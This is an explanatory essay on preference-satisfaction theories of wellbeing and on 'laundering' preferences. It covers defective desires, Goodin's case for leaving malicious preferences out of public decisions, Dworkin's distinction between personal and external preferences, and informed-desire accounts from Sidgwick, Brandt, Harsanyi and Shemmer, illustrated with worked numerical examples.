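# Laundering preferences: when satisfying informed, endorsed and undistorted preferences improves wellbeing

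## Preference satisfaction as a theory of wellbeing, and why preferences are filtered

Preference satisfaction theory is the view that a person is better off to the extent that what they prefer is the case. Few of its defenders count every preference, because people want things that make them ill, things that concern only strangers, things they wish they did not want, and things they learned to want because nothing better was open to them. Many defenders remove or correct some preferences before judging how well off a person is. Philosophers call this laundering, and they disagree about which conditions a preference must meet to count, and whether there should be any.

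The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines wellbeing as what is ultimately good for the person whose life it is. This excludes things that are good for someone only because of their effects, such as medicine, and things that are good without being good for anyone, such as a painting's artistic merit. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) divides theories of wellbeing into three kinds, a division that has become standard. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, benefit people whether or not they want them. Preference satisfaction theorists hold that wellbeing depends on whether people get what they want. Suppose a woman strongly wants her friends not to deceive her, but they do, and she never finds out. A hedonist sees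 no loss if her experience is unchanged. A preference satisfaction theorist says her life is worse because she wanted honesty, and an objective list theorist may say it is worse regardless of what she wanted.

### What the theory counts

Philosophers mostly write about desires and economists about preferences, but the theory is the same. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that a desire is satisfied if the desired state of affairs occurs, even if the person does not know about it or feel anything. If I want my brother's book to find a publisher, a false report that it has will cheer me up without satisfying the desire.

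Only intrinsic preferences, meaning preferences for something for its own sake, count toward wellbeing. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the example of wanting to turn on a CD player in order to hear the Pixies. Hearing the band benefits the listener, and pressing the button adds no further benefit. The restriction also explains why a skier who wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of a trip gains nothing from the snowfall if she has to cancel. But it may exclude a little too much. Heathwood observes that a father who hopes for top marks on his son's report card seems to gain something when they arrive, even if he wants them only as a means.

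Stronger desires count for more, and frustration counts against a person as satisfaction counts for them. Write D for the set of a person's intrinsic desires and s(i) for the strength of desire i. Let x(i, o) be +1 if option o satisfies that desire and −1 if it frustrates it. The person's wellbeing under option o is then

W(o) = Σ s(i) · x(i, o), summed over every desire i in D.

Parfit calls this the total net sum of desire-fulfilment. He notes that the choice of unit does not affect which option ranks highest, provided one can compare the strengths of different desires.

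Defenders disagree about which desires count and how much. Some would give extra weight to desires a person has held for years. Heathwood's version requires a desire and its object to overlap in time, so fame that arrives after someone has stopped wanting it is no benefit. Parfit doubts that adding up desires is the right method, and prefers to count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole.

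### Why people hold it

The main attraction of the preference satisfaction theory is the idea that a person's good should not be alien to them. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for someone must connect with what they would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, and that to deny this would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* treats this passage as the influential statement of the idea. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving them something that does not appeal to them and never will. The theory can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everybody, since nearly everybody wants them.

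A second attraction is respect for people's own judgement. The economist John Harsanyi called this preference autonomy, and wrote in 1977 that in deciding what is good for an individual "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists also had a practical motive. Pleasures are inside people's heads and hard to measure, but choices seemed to reveal preferences, which economists could then rank and price.

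Supporters of the theory saw reason to correct preferences from early on. Railton's principle concerns what a person would find attractive "at least if he were rational and aware", and Harsanyi later appealed to the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. But the further a condition takes us from what someone wants now, the weaker the case that the theory respects their judgement, and the greater the risk that they won't care about what it counts as good for them.

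### Desires whose satisfaction seems to do no good

Critics have listed many kinds of desires they consider defective. The first seven kinds here come from Heathwood's 2005 paper, and the other five come from Heathwood's later survey.

- Ill-informed: a thirsty walker wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted.
- Irrational: a man knows he needs the dentist's drill and still wants no part of it.
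- Base or malicious: a terrorist wants nothing more than to see children suffer.
- Poorly cultivated: someone prefers piped lift music to Mozart.
- Pointless: a person wants only to count blades of grass, a case from John Rawls.
- Artificially aroused: an insomniac wants a vacuum-powered haircutting kit after a night of infomercials.
- Self-punishing: a guilty man wants to be badly off, and takes a miserable job.
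- Remote: a traveller wants a sick stranger to recover, and never learns that the stranger did.
- Disowned: an addict wakes each day with a strong desire for a drug that gives no pleasure.
- Self-sacrificing: a witness wants to tell the truth at great cost to herself.
- Adaptive: a person who cannot get what he wants comes to want what he can get.
- Outdated: someone who longed for years to skydive at forty dreads it when the birthday comes.

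From cases like these Heathwood extracts a common argument:

1. There are defective desires, that is, desires whose satisfaction does not make the person better off.
2. If the theory that counts all actual desires is true, there are no defective desires.
3. Therefore that theory is not true.

Many writers have thought this argument decisive. James Griffin called the objection to counting actual desires "overwhelming". The argument is valid, so a defender must reject a premise or change the theory. Heathwood rejects a premise, arguing that satisfying a desire can be good in itself even when it is bad on the whole. Launderers accept the conclusion and change the theory so that it no longer counts the desires that cause the problem.

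Most of the attention has gone to four conditions. The first requires the preference to be informed, and is meant to deal with the polluted river. The second requires it to be about the person's own life, and is meant to deal with the stranger's recovery. The third requires endorsement, meaning that the person approves of having the preference, and is meant to deal with the addict. The fourth excludes preferences that arose from oppression or deprivation, and is meant to deal with adaptive preferences. A condition is too strong if it excludes preferences whose satisfaction benefits the person, and too weak if it admits ones whose satisfaction does not. All four have trouble with the grass-counter and the terrorist. Heathwood finds it hard to see why full and vivid information must always extinguish such desires. He reports that some critics suspect theorists who expect this result of unconsciously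 assuming that idealisation removes desires for things it is not good to get.

### Three questions that run together

The terrorist example also shows how easily people debating wellbeing can switch between three questions: how well his life is going for him, what would be good evidence of that, and whether his satisfaction should carry any weight when other people decide what to do.

Heathwood answers that the terrorist is well off, and that this is part of what makes the case maddening. It doesn't follow that his being well off is a good thing, or that anyone should let him carry on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the general point that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, and that someone could hold a highly elitist view of the good life while opposing all paternalistic interference.

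On a constitutive view, satisfying a preference is itself the benefit, whereas on an evidential view the preference is only a sign of what benefits the person. For example, a patient's choice between two treatments is informative because she knows her own body. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is preference satisfaction but accept that preferences can be evidence of welfare.

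In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, Vallentyne (1991) uses a numerical example to examine what should count in decisions. Robert must play either disco or opera for Maria. She likes disco and dislikes opera. He likes both equally, but also enjoys making her listen to music she dislikes. Disco gives each of them 60 units of welfare. Opera gives Maria nothing and Robert 120, half of it from spite. If everything counts, the options tie at 120. If the welfare Robert gets from spite does not count, disco wins by 120 to 60, which seems right.

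In Vallentyne's next version, the only change is that Maria has a meddlesome desire that Robert listen to opera, strong enough that opera gives her 70 in all. With the suspect welfare left out, disco still scores higher, at 120 to 60. But Maria gets only 60 from disco, and Robert also gets more from opera, so the rule that ignores suspect welfare picks the option that is worse for both. Vallentyne concludes that a moral theory should discount such welfare without ignoring it. He doesn't deny that Robert and Maria receive it. A rule about what to count in public can therefore be sound even if it is a poor account of what is good for Robert, and objections to the rule may not apply to the account.

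### Filters and idealisations

Laundering takes two forms. A filter keeps some of the person's existing desires and ignores the others:

F(o) = Σ s(i) · x(i, o), summed over every i in D that passes the conditions.

An idealisation replaces the existing desires with those the person would have under better conditions. If D′ is that new set and s′(i) the strength of each desire in it, then

I(o) = Σ s′(i) · x(i, o), summed over every i in D′.

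The term "informed preferences" is ambiguous. Egonsson (2006) distinguishes two readings of the requirement that preferences be rational. The weak reading only disqualifies some actual preferences, while the positive reading also gives weight to preferences the person does not have but would have if rational. The positive reading raises the question of why anyone should care about a desire that nobody has. Egonsson thinks the weak reading faces a similar difficulty, because it is unclear why we should refuse to satisfy a desire someone does have just because they would lack it in a situation they are not in.

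Preferences can be idealised to different degrees. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes the actual preferences people happen to have from informed preferences, which they are able to form with accurate information and careful judgement, and ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed and ideal theories also require some consistency, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Richard Arneson's view, as Voorhoeve describes it, combines the two forms of laundering. It equates welfare with the satisfaction of a person's ideally rational, self-regarding preferences, so it first idealises preferences and then filters out those that are not self-regarding.

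### A worked example

In an invented case, Irena can stay in her village or move to the city. She has five intrinsic desires that bear on the choice, and each fails at most one of the four conditions.

| Desire | Strength | Option that satisfies it | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| To live in her grandmother's house, which she does not know is full of toxic mould | 8 | Stay | Informed |
| That a clinic abroad, which she will never visit, stay open (a city salary would let her fund it) | 3 | Move | Self-regarding |
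| To play the slot machines every night, a desire she wishes she did not have | 5 | Move | Endorsed |
| To have her brothers manage her money, because her family never let girls handle any | 6 | Stay | Formed without oppression |
| To design bridges | 4 | Move | None |

Staying satisfies desires worth 8 + 6 = 14 and frustrates desires worth 3 + 5 + 4 = 12, for a net score of +2. Moving satisfies the desires that staying frustrates, and vice versa, so it scores −2. We now add the conditions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in force.

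| Conditions in force | Stay | Move | Better for Irena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | Stay |
| Informed | −6 | +6 | Move |
| Informed, self-regarding | −3 | +3 | Move |
| Informed, self-regarding, endorsed | +2 | −2 | Stay |
| All four | −4 | +4 | Move |

The ranking reverses three times. A theorist who accepts three of the conditions and one who accepts all four will disagree about what is good for Irena, even though they agree on every fact about her. A condition's effect also depends on which other conditions are imposed. The endorsement condition alone raises the score for staying from +2 to +7, but when it is added to the information and self-regarding conditions, it changes the verdict from the city back to the village.

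The table omits the illness that the mould would cause. That illness would frustrate many of Irena's later desires, and Heathwood's reply to the argument from defective desires depends on counting those desires. The table also assumes that she would have the same five desires wherever she lived. Parfit imagines someone who stays at home with *King Lear* and is glad of it, but who would have been just as glad if they had gone to a party. If we judge both evenings by the desires the person has in the one that happens, whichever one happens turns out better. Heathwood concludes, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, that we should score each option by the desires the person would have in it.

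Filtering and idealising can also give different results from the same information. Suppose that full knowledge of both lives would rid Irena of her desire for the house and give her a new desire, of strength 9, to live among people who knew her grandparents. A filter for information just removes her desire for the house, and moving wins by +6 to −6. An idealisation also adds the new desire, and staying wins by +3 to −3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports the filter here, arguing that on a desire theory, satisfying a desire she would have but does not have is no benefit to her, and that anyone who thinks it is has moved to an objective list theory.

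## Goodin's case for leaving some preferences out of public decisions

*Laundering Preferences*, a 1986 essay by Robert Goodin, the political philosopher who coined the phrase, is about which preferences a government should count when it adds up everyone's and picks a policy. Goodin reprinted it in a 1995 book. His purpose differs from that of the conditions that kept reversing Irena's ranking, which were meant to work out what is good for her.

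Preference utilitarians hold that the best policy is the one that satisfies people's preferences most overall. As Goodin puts the problem, a count of that kind cannot tell the satisfaction a starving person gets from food from the satisfaction a sadist gets from cruelty. The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, reviews the standard examples. In one, from Bernard Williams, a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, and the utilitarian sum may favour removing them. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantastic, because no actual Nazi wanted Jews gone intensely enough to outweigh what the Jews suffered. Chang answers that numbers can make up for intensity. Suppose that removal costs each of M victims L units of welfare and gives each of N bigots g units. It raises the total whenever

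N / M > L / g.

If each victim loses 1,000 units and each bigot gains one, the bigots' gains outweigh the victims' losses once bigots outnumber victims by more than a thousand to one. Counting prejudice at a tenth of its strength only raises that ratio to ten thousand to one, so Chang thinks a liberal theory has to exclude prejudice entirely. Vallentyne wanted to discount Robert's spite without ignoring it, but under that approach the preferences of a large enough majority could still outweigh the harm to Williams's minority.

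### Blocking results and refusing inputs

The usual liberal remedy is to give people rights. Goodin calls this an output filter, because it removes certain options from consideration no matter how much people want them. With an input filter, officials refuse to count certain preferences and then decide according to the rest.

Protecting people with rights and ignoring malicious preferences can lead to different policies, because malice can still affect the choice among the options that a right leaves open. Suppose a right stops a council from driving a minority out of town, and the council must decide where to build a clinic. A site in the minority's district would give people 50 units of welfare through better health, and a site across town would give them 40. Some of the majority want the minority to do badly, and would get 15 units from seeing the clinic built across town. If the right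 is the only safeguard, the site across town wins by 55 to 50. If officials also ignore the ill will, the site in the minority's district wins by 50 to 40.

Goodin also doubts that anyone can say where the protected area lies. If it covers only actions that affect nobody else, it is empty, because every action affects other people. John Stuart Mill drew the boundary around the interests that ought to count as rights, but then using the boundary to justify those rights is circular. Goodin finds a better basis in respect for persons, who need room to pursue their own projects. But people show disrespect through their attitudes as well as their actions. A government that weighs the wish to humiliate someone, and only then finds that a right forbids acting on it, has already insulted that person. Goodin would still keep rights as a second line of defence.

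This last argument concerns what the state owes to the target of a preference, so it would hold even if humiliating people benefited a bigot more than anything else in his life.

### Five grounds for exclusion

Goodin wants to justify the input filter without bringing in outside values, so he looks for reasons within people's own preferences. The least controversial is that choices can misrepresent what people want. People may choose in ignorance of the alternatives or of their own future desires, or be swayed by how someone has framed the options. Elsewhere in the book he gives the example of taxes for roads and sewers. Everyone tries to evade the taxes, yet would rather everyone paid and had sewers than nobody paid and nobody had them. An official who disregards the evasion is therefore doing what these people want. This reason relies only on people's own preferences, but it justifies correcting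 the evidence about a preference, not the preference itself. It gives no grounds for disregarding a sadist's preference when his careful choices reflect what he wants.

People may also agree to give up meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same. A Catholic and a Protestant who would each like to ban the other's services may both do better by dropping the demand. Goodin allows such an agreement to be implicit or even hypothetical. Unlike an actual agreement, a hypothetical one rests on what each party wants only if each would gain from it, and a secure majority might not. Goodin concedes later in the essay that the majority will never need the forbearance of some "persistent minorities", and Williams's minority seems to be one of these. He also concedes that only moral principle can explain why majorities put up with rules protecting such minorities.

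The third ground is that some people have preferences about their preferences. A man may flinch at foreign accents and be ashamed of it. Goodin would count the preferences this man wishes he had and ignore those he wishes he did not have. In a note he takes up Martin Hollis's objection that if preferences differ only in strength, a weak wish to be rid of a desire has no reason to outweigh the strong desire itself. Goodin accepts that one must then appeal to people's self-respect, or to a distinction between what they value and what moves them. Either appeal adds a premise about which of a person's preferences have authority, though that premise is still about the person. This third ground only helps with reluctant bigots, because unrepentant ones have no preference against their bigotry for officials to appeal to.

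Goodin's fourth ground appeals to preferences that people have by implication, whether or not they admit to them. He borrows Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who fully understands the risks and still refuses to fasten his seat belt. Given the driver's plans and commitments, Dworkin thinks it safe to predict that his calculations contain an inconsistency, and Goodin infers that officials may act on the preference those plans and commitments imply. But Dworkin predicts the inconsistency without finding it, and some drivers may hate seat belts enough to accept a small risk. An official who overrules those drivers as well is relying on the value of health, not on anything they want.

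A more ambitious example draws on Jon Elster's account of Hegel's master and slave. A master who treats his slave as a thing can get no real recognition from him, just as a nation would gain nothing from diplomatic recognition by its own colony. Goodin argues that, similarly, a sadist finds it more satisfying to kick a man than a dog only because society grants the man greater dignity. If the sadist got his way and public policy reduced men to the level of dogs, the extra satisfaction would vanish. His private desire therefore implies a preference that public policy respect human dignity, and Goodin concludes that officials should serve this implicit preference and ignore the sadist's explicit demands.

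It is doubtful that this argument works. Some sadists just want to cause pain and don't care about the victim's social standing. The majority in Williams's example want the minority gone, and don't need the minority to have dignity either. Even a sadist of Goodin's kind could ask for a single exemption, say one prisoner to torment in a society that otherwise respects people, and he would still enjoy it. The argument also depends on what the sadist would find satisfying, but on a preference satisfaction theory, a man who wants others degraded gets what he wants when they are degraded, even if he doesn't enjoy it.

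If the argument works, it also has the odd consequence that officials should protect human dignity because doing so makes hurting people more enjoyable for sadists. This reason relies on the sadist's own preferences, as Goodin promised, but it makes the victim's protection depend on the tastes of the person who wants to hurt him.

Goodin takes his fifth ground, which concerns the reason for adding up preferences at all, from Harsanyi. Harsanyi holds that a utilitarian's moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. He would exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total even when they are what he calls true preferences, meaning those that survive full information and careful reasoning. Someone with malicious preferences remains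 a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", so his other preferences still count.

This argument covers the clear-headed, unrepentant sadist, and it holds however many sadists there are. But it no longer draws the reason for excluding sadistic preferences from the sadist's own preferences, so Goodin treats it as a point about the logic of collective decisions. Other utilitarians reject the premise. J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels us because sadists do harm. Harsanyi also had no test for which preferences are antisocial. He mentioned Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, observed that Nelson gave no clear criterion for it, and left the problem for another occasion. A criterion matters most for resentment, because people resent those who oppress them as well as luckier neighbours.

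Goodin allows that more thorough laundering may require ideals that do not come from anyone's wants. In *Consistency between tastes and values*, the economists Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000) judged that no convincing method had emerged since his essay. They propose a test based on a person's own values. They suppose that everyone shares his tastes, combine those tastes by whatever rule he accepts, and ask whether he finds the result acceptable. A politician who campaigns against illegal immigration while employing an illegal immigrant as a babysitter fails the test. He could pass by giving up either the babysitter or the campaign, and Gravel and colleagues admit that their test does not determine which. A bigot whose principles match his tastes would pass without changing either.

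### What voters leave out for themselves

Goodin believes that citizens do much of this laundering themselves, so officials may need to do less of it. He thinks people have several sets of preferences at once, some selfish and some public-spirited, and that collective decisions bring out the public-spirited ones. Anthropologists who observed Thai village meetings found that people often voted differently on public works than they had said they would, and that community values became more important as discussion went on. American researchers found that "symbolic values" predicted presidential votes far better than self-interest did, and that voters rewarded politicians for improvements in the national economy rather than in their own finances.

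Goodin's explanation is the paradox of voting, which he says is not the explanation given by those who studied the economic vote. One vote almost never decides an election, so nobody has a selfish reason to cast it, but people can still have reason to vote to take a moral stand. For the same reason, they can also vote out of malice with little risk to their own interests. Goodin grants in a note that people may behave more fanatically in politics than in their personal lives. A less flattering explanation of the economic findings is that voters may treat national growth as better evidence of a government's competence than their own pay.

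His other illustration is about how people value future benefits. A forty-year-old has some reason to discount later benefits because he may not live to enjoy them. Using mid-century mortality figures, Goodin puts this discount rate at around 0.4 per cent a year for an American and 2.15 per cent for an Indian. At those rates, a benefit thirty years away is worth 89 per cent of an immediate one to the American and 53 per cent to the Indian. Societies outlive their members, so some economists wanted planners to overrule citizens who apply their personal rates to public projects. Goodin thinks this is seldom necessary, since people seem willing to vote for projects that will pay off only after their deaths. He offers this as an impression. People who save for their grandchildren take an equally long view in their private decisions.

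Goodin accepts that "principled malevolence" would still get through, and suggests handling it through the rules of legislative debate. Members of the US Congress may not disparage any state of the Union, and he would extend the same courtesy to citizens, so that nobody could give openly racist reasons for a bill in debate. This rule is much weaker than the input filter he argued for, because legislators could still vote for the bill and racist preferences would still influence the outcome through their votes. Goodin admits that the result would be little more than a polite fiction, but values it as a gesture that protects people's self-respect.

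### Preferences about what other people get

Ronald Dworkin proposed a more general rule about which preferences to leave out in The New York Review of Books in 1976, ten years before Goodin's essay. He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what goods and opportunities others get. His main example was the University of Texas Law School, which in the 1940s turned away a black applicant named Sweatt because state law allowed only whites to attend. A white applicant might favour that law because it improved his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he had contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that utilitarians should count only personal preferences. He thought utilitarianism is attractive because it seems to treat everyone as an equal, and that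 it stops doing so if people's prospects depend on how much others respect or like them.

He applied this to kindly preferences as well as hostile ones. Suppose 100 people want a swimming pool, 120 equally keen people want a theatre, and 30 people who would use neither favour the pool because they admire athletes. If everyone counts, the pool wins by 130 to 120. Dworkin called this double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out the 30 undercounts them and denies them equal concern. Chang agrees that it looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that external preferences should not count.

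Michael Winger, a reader of the magazine, objected that the case for welfare programmes or charity must also depend on external preferences. Dworkin's essay provides the basis for a reply. The poor have personal preferences for food and housing, and one can argue, without appealing to anyone's preferences, that a more equal society is more just.

Chang keeps the distinction but defends it differently. He argues that someone who adopts utilitarianism out of equal concern for everybody has reason to disregard preferences that deny such concern, including a preference for favouring one's own group without wishing anyone else harm. Harsanyi at first counted altruistic preferences but later excluded all external ones. But Chang thinks Dworkin goes too far in also ignoring preferences about one's own life that derive from moral views, such as an environmentalist's wish to recycle. A planner who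 followed Dworkin would consider only the time and effort recycling takes, and so would have a reason to discourage it. Chang would count the environmentalist's preference about her own conduct but not her preference about everyone else's. Similarly, he would count a person's wish not to encounter pornography, but not the wish to stop others looking at it.

The line is hard to draw in practice. A white student's preference for white classmates is about who he studies with, but it may come from contempt for black people. Dworkin thought such preferences were so entangled with prejudice that, where prejudice is widespread, no utilitarian argument for disadvantaging its targets can be fair. Chang's more generous rule seems to have trouble with this case because the student's preference, like the recycler's, concerns his own life and derives from his political views.

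Chang accepts that his theory is no longer welfarist, meaning that it does not judge policies by people's levels of utility alone. Goodin insists that he has not abandoned utility, since facts about why people want things are still facts about their utility. He is right about those facts, but he also needs a rule for deciding which of them disqualify a preference. In Harsanyi's and Chang's arguments, that rule comes from a commitment to sympathy or equal respect, which a sadist need not share.

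### Whether the sadist benefits

*Evil Pleasure* describes two superheroes who do the same good and inflict the same suffering on criminals, but only one of them enjoys the suffering. If the enjoyment makes the sadistic hero better off, a utilitarian who counts all wellbeing has to prefer the world with him, which seems wrong. One response is to deny that he is better off. Geoffrey Scarre argued that sadistic pleasures undermine the self-respect that happiness requires, but a reply, *Scarre on Evil Pleasures*, finds it plausible only that they partly undermine it.

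The other response is to accept that he is better off but give this no weight. Harsanyi's position leads to this response, because his principle of preference autonomy implies that a well-informed and rational sadist gains something when he gets what he wants, and Harsanyi leaves that gain out of the total. An agreement to forgo meddlesome preferences doesn't show that satisfying them would do the person no good either. Preferences about preferences could bear more directly on wellbeing, but showing that they do takes a further argument. The man who is ashamed of flinching at foreign accents has given officials a reason to ignore his wish for a neighbourhood without them, but he might still be better off living in such a neighbourhood.

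## What it takes for a preference to be informed

The information condition is meant to benefit the person who has the preference, whereas Goodin wanted officials to ignore some preferences for the sake of other people. Its defenders hold that satisfying a preference does not benefit someone who would not have it if they knew the facts. They disagree about which facts matter, how well the person must understand them, and what to ask the person once they are informed.

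Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that preferences should be informed because people should judge an option by what it would really be like. He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenter might have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, or change the order of tasting, without knowing which flavour will win. Sobel is replying to David Enoch, who argued that improving a procedure makes sense only when there is an independent truth for it to find, as when we put new batteries in a watch so that it shows the correct time. The reply is convincing for ice cream, but it is less clear that it applies to careers and marriages, which nobody can sample quickly.

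Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Clear liquids would help, but he would find them distasteful. Suppose also that his craving goes back to childhood, when his mother brought him milk whenever he was ill. And suppose the hotel serves a bitter tea that would do him as much good as water. People who have acquired the taste love it, but Lonnie would find it revolting. If we go by his actual desires, he should have the milk. Different versions of the information condition favour milk, water or tea.

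### Facts foreseen and facts felt

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick started from Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. Sidgwick pointed out that people often desire what they know is bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. They foresee the bad effects but do not feel them in advance, so the knowledge weakens the desire too little. He therefore proposed measuring how good a thing is by how strongly someone would desire it, "supposing the desirer to possess a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. The person must also think the thing attainable, because prudent people suppress their desires for things out of reach, such as great wealth or perfect health, without thinking those things any less good.

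This measures the goodness of a thing apart from its consequences, so a glass of milk that tastes as comforting as Lonnie expects is good in this sense. Sidgwick had to include consequences to define what is good on the whole. He saw that a lack of later regret would not be enough, because some conduct changes what people want, and a man may live until death as a contented pig "when he might have been something better". So Sidgwick compared all the options from the present. A man's future good is whatever he would "now desire and seek on the whole" if he had "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination" where each available course would lead. By this test water is better for Lonnie, since he would feel now both the comfort of the milk and the bad night after it, and would also know how the tea would taste to him.

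Sidgwick thought this definition intelligible, and noted that it contains no value judgement because it refers only to what someone would in fact desire. He still preferred another, on which my good is what I would desire "if my desires were in harmony with reason" and I considered only my own existence. John Rawls later drew on the purely factual version. In the passages of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that Heathwood quotes, a person's good depends on "the most rational long-term plan of life". This is the plan the person would choose after considering, "in the light of all the relevant facts", how it would feel to live out each alternative, and so working out which plan "would best realize his more fundamental desires". Rawls called this kind of careful reflection deliberative rationality.

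Rawls's test applies to plans, so a passing craving matters only as far as it fits into a plan. Lonnie's plan presumably includes getting well, which means drinking water tonight. If he intends to live in the country for years, his plan might also include learning to like the tea.

### What repeated exposure does to a desire

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, cognitive psychotherapy, a process that exposes desires to the greatest possible influence of facts and logic. It consists of "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The person may use the science of the day, facts that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, they go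 over only the items that would have some specific effect on their desires. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns against confusing this process with the clinical treatment of the same name.

Goodin's man who flinches at foreign accents shows how this could work. Suppose that a teacher with a foreign accent bullied him at school.

1. He came to associate the accent with being hurt, and the aversion spread to other people who sound similar. Psychologists call this stimulus generalisation. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives much the same example, of resenting a stranger whose accent recalls a bad teacher.
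2. He now calls to mind the facts that bear on the aversion: his neighbour is not the teacher and has never hurt him.
3. He pictures these facts vividly at a suitable moment, perhaps when he hears the neighbour's voice through the wall.
4. He does this again and again. He keeps meeting the accent without the harm, so the association weakens.
5. If the aversion disappears, it was irrational. If it would survive any amount of this, it is rational.

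Brandt doesn't allow anyone to influence the process through prestige, rewards and punishments, evaluative language, or by inducing feelings such as relaxation. Any of these could bring in values from outside. A friend may tell the man that his neighbour is harmless, but not that he ought to be ashamed of himself.

Under this test, a desire can qualify as rational just by being hard to extinguish. Brandt accepted this, and counted as rational those desires that nothing can extinguish because people have "so firmly learned" them at an early age. If Lonnie's craving is one of these, his desire for milk is rational, and milk is good for him even if his desire to recover is stronger. Sennett's example is an alcoholic who keeps drinking after his family has left him and he has lost his job. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* argues that Brandt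 has found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones. But the test doesn't seem to do that either, since the alcoholic's craving passes it.

Brandt's limit on information can also leave mistakes uncorrected. If medicine in Lonnie's day could not detect his dehydration, he would never have to confront the fact that matters most. Rosati (1995) thinks this limit invites fairly obvious objections and that requiring full information is the natural response.

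### Judgement and understanding

Harsanyi relies on a person's considered judgement, so his account doesn't require the craving to be extinguished. His 1977 definition of true preferences requires "all the relevant factual information", careful reasoning and "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". In the later paper, informed preferences are those a person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than A. Ron's informed preference is for A, and by the same reasoning Lonnie's is for water.

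Harsanyi also considers a drug addict who decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, but seldom has the willpower to resist it. If the addict seems serious about stopping, for instance because he seeks medical help, Harsanyi takes the decision to be his informed preference, whatever his urges. People with the same information may still want different things. Another addict might think just as carefully and decide to carry on, and Harsanyi would accept that as an informed preference too. He expects most dying patients in severe pain to want strong painkillers, but mentions that Freud refused them in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly.

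Harsanyi adds that a preference must be genuine. He excludes compulsions, such as a neurotic's need to wash his hands many times a day, and tastes that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable. People with such tastes may be ignorant about themselves, but the hand-washer can know everything relevant and still wash his hands. Being genuine is therefore a separate condition from being informed, and it needs its own defence.

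In James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986), an informed desire is one "formed by appreciation of the nature of its object", which takes insight, good concepts and freedom from logical error, but not necessarily full information. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, Welfare, Utility and Quality of Life*, a standard this demanding makes the occurrence of a desire much less important and the nature of its object much more important. The entry suggests that wellbeing might simply consist in having good things, which we could list. To avoid this conclusion, a preference satisfaction theorist has to explain why someone who properly appreciates friendship must also desire it for it to be good for them.

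Griffin also saw that satisfying a desire someone would have after much education may be useless to them now. "You would do me no favour by giving me caviar now", he wrote, unless it was part of training his palate. The same objection could apply to giving Lonnie the tea.

### From informed self to adviser

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how a theory can end up recommending the tea after a series of reasonable improvements to the person. Someone may misjudge an option because they know too little about the alternatives, so we give them information about every life they could lead. They may not understand it, so we improve their intellect. They may not know what those lives are like, so we let them experience each one. Finally, we make them instrumentally rational, or good at choosing means to their ends. The resulting person has learned to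 love the tea and wants a cup. If Lonnie's good is whatever this person wants, we should bring him a drink that will make him gag. Shemmer's own example is an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants to work on a hard mathematical problem.

The opposite problem arises when the informed self lacks a desire that the actual person has good reason to have. Lonnie wants a doctor to explain what is wrong with him, and it seems good for him to find out. The fully informed Lonnie already knows, so he has no wish for an explanation. Consider the analysis:

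x is good for A if and only if A would want x if A were fully informed.

On this analysis, no information or advice is ever good for anybody, because supposing that A is fully informed removes the ignorance that made the information or advice worth having. Shope (1978) named this kind of mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and found it in Rawls's definition of "good" and in several theories of knowledge. The mistake is to test for something by imagining a change that would alter the thing being tested, like switching on a light to see whether a room is dark.

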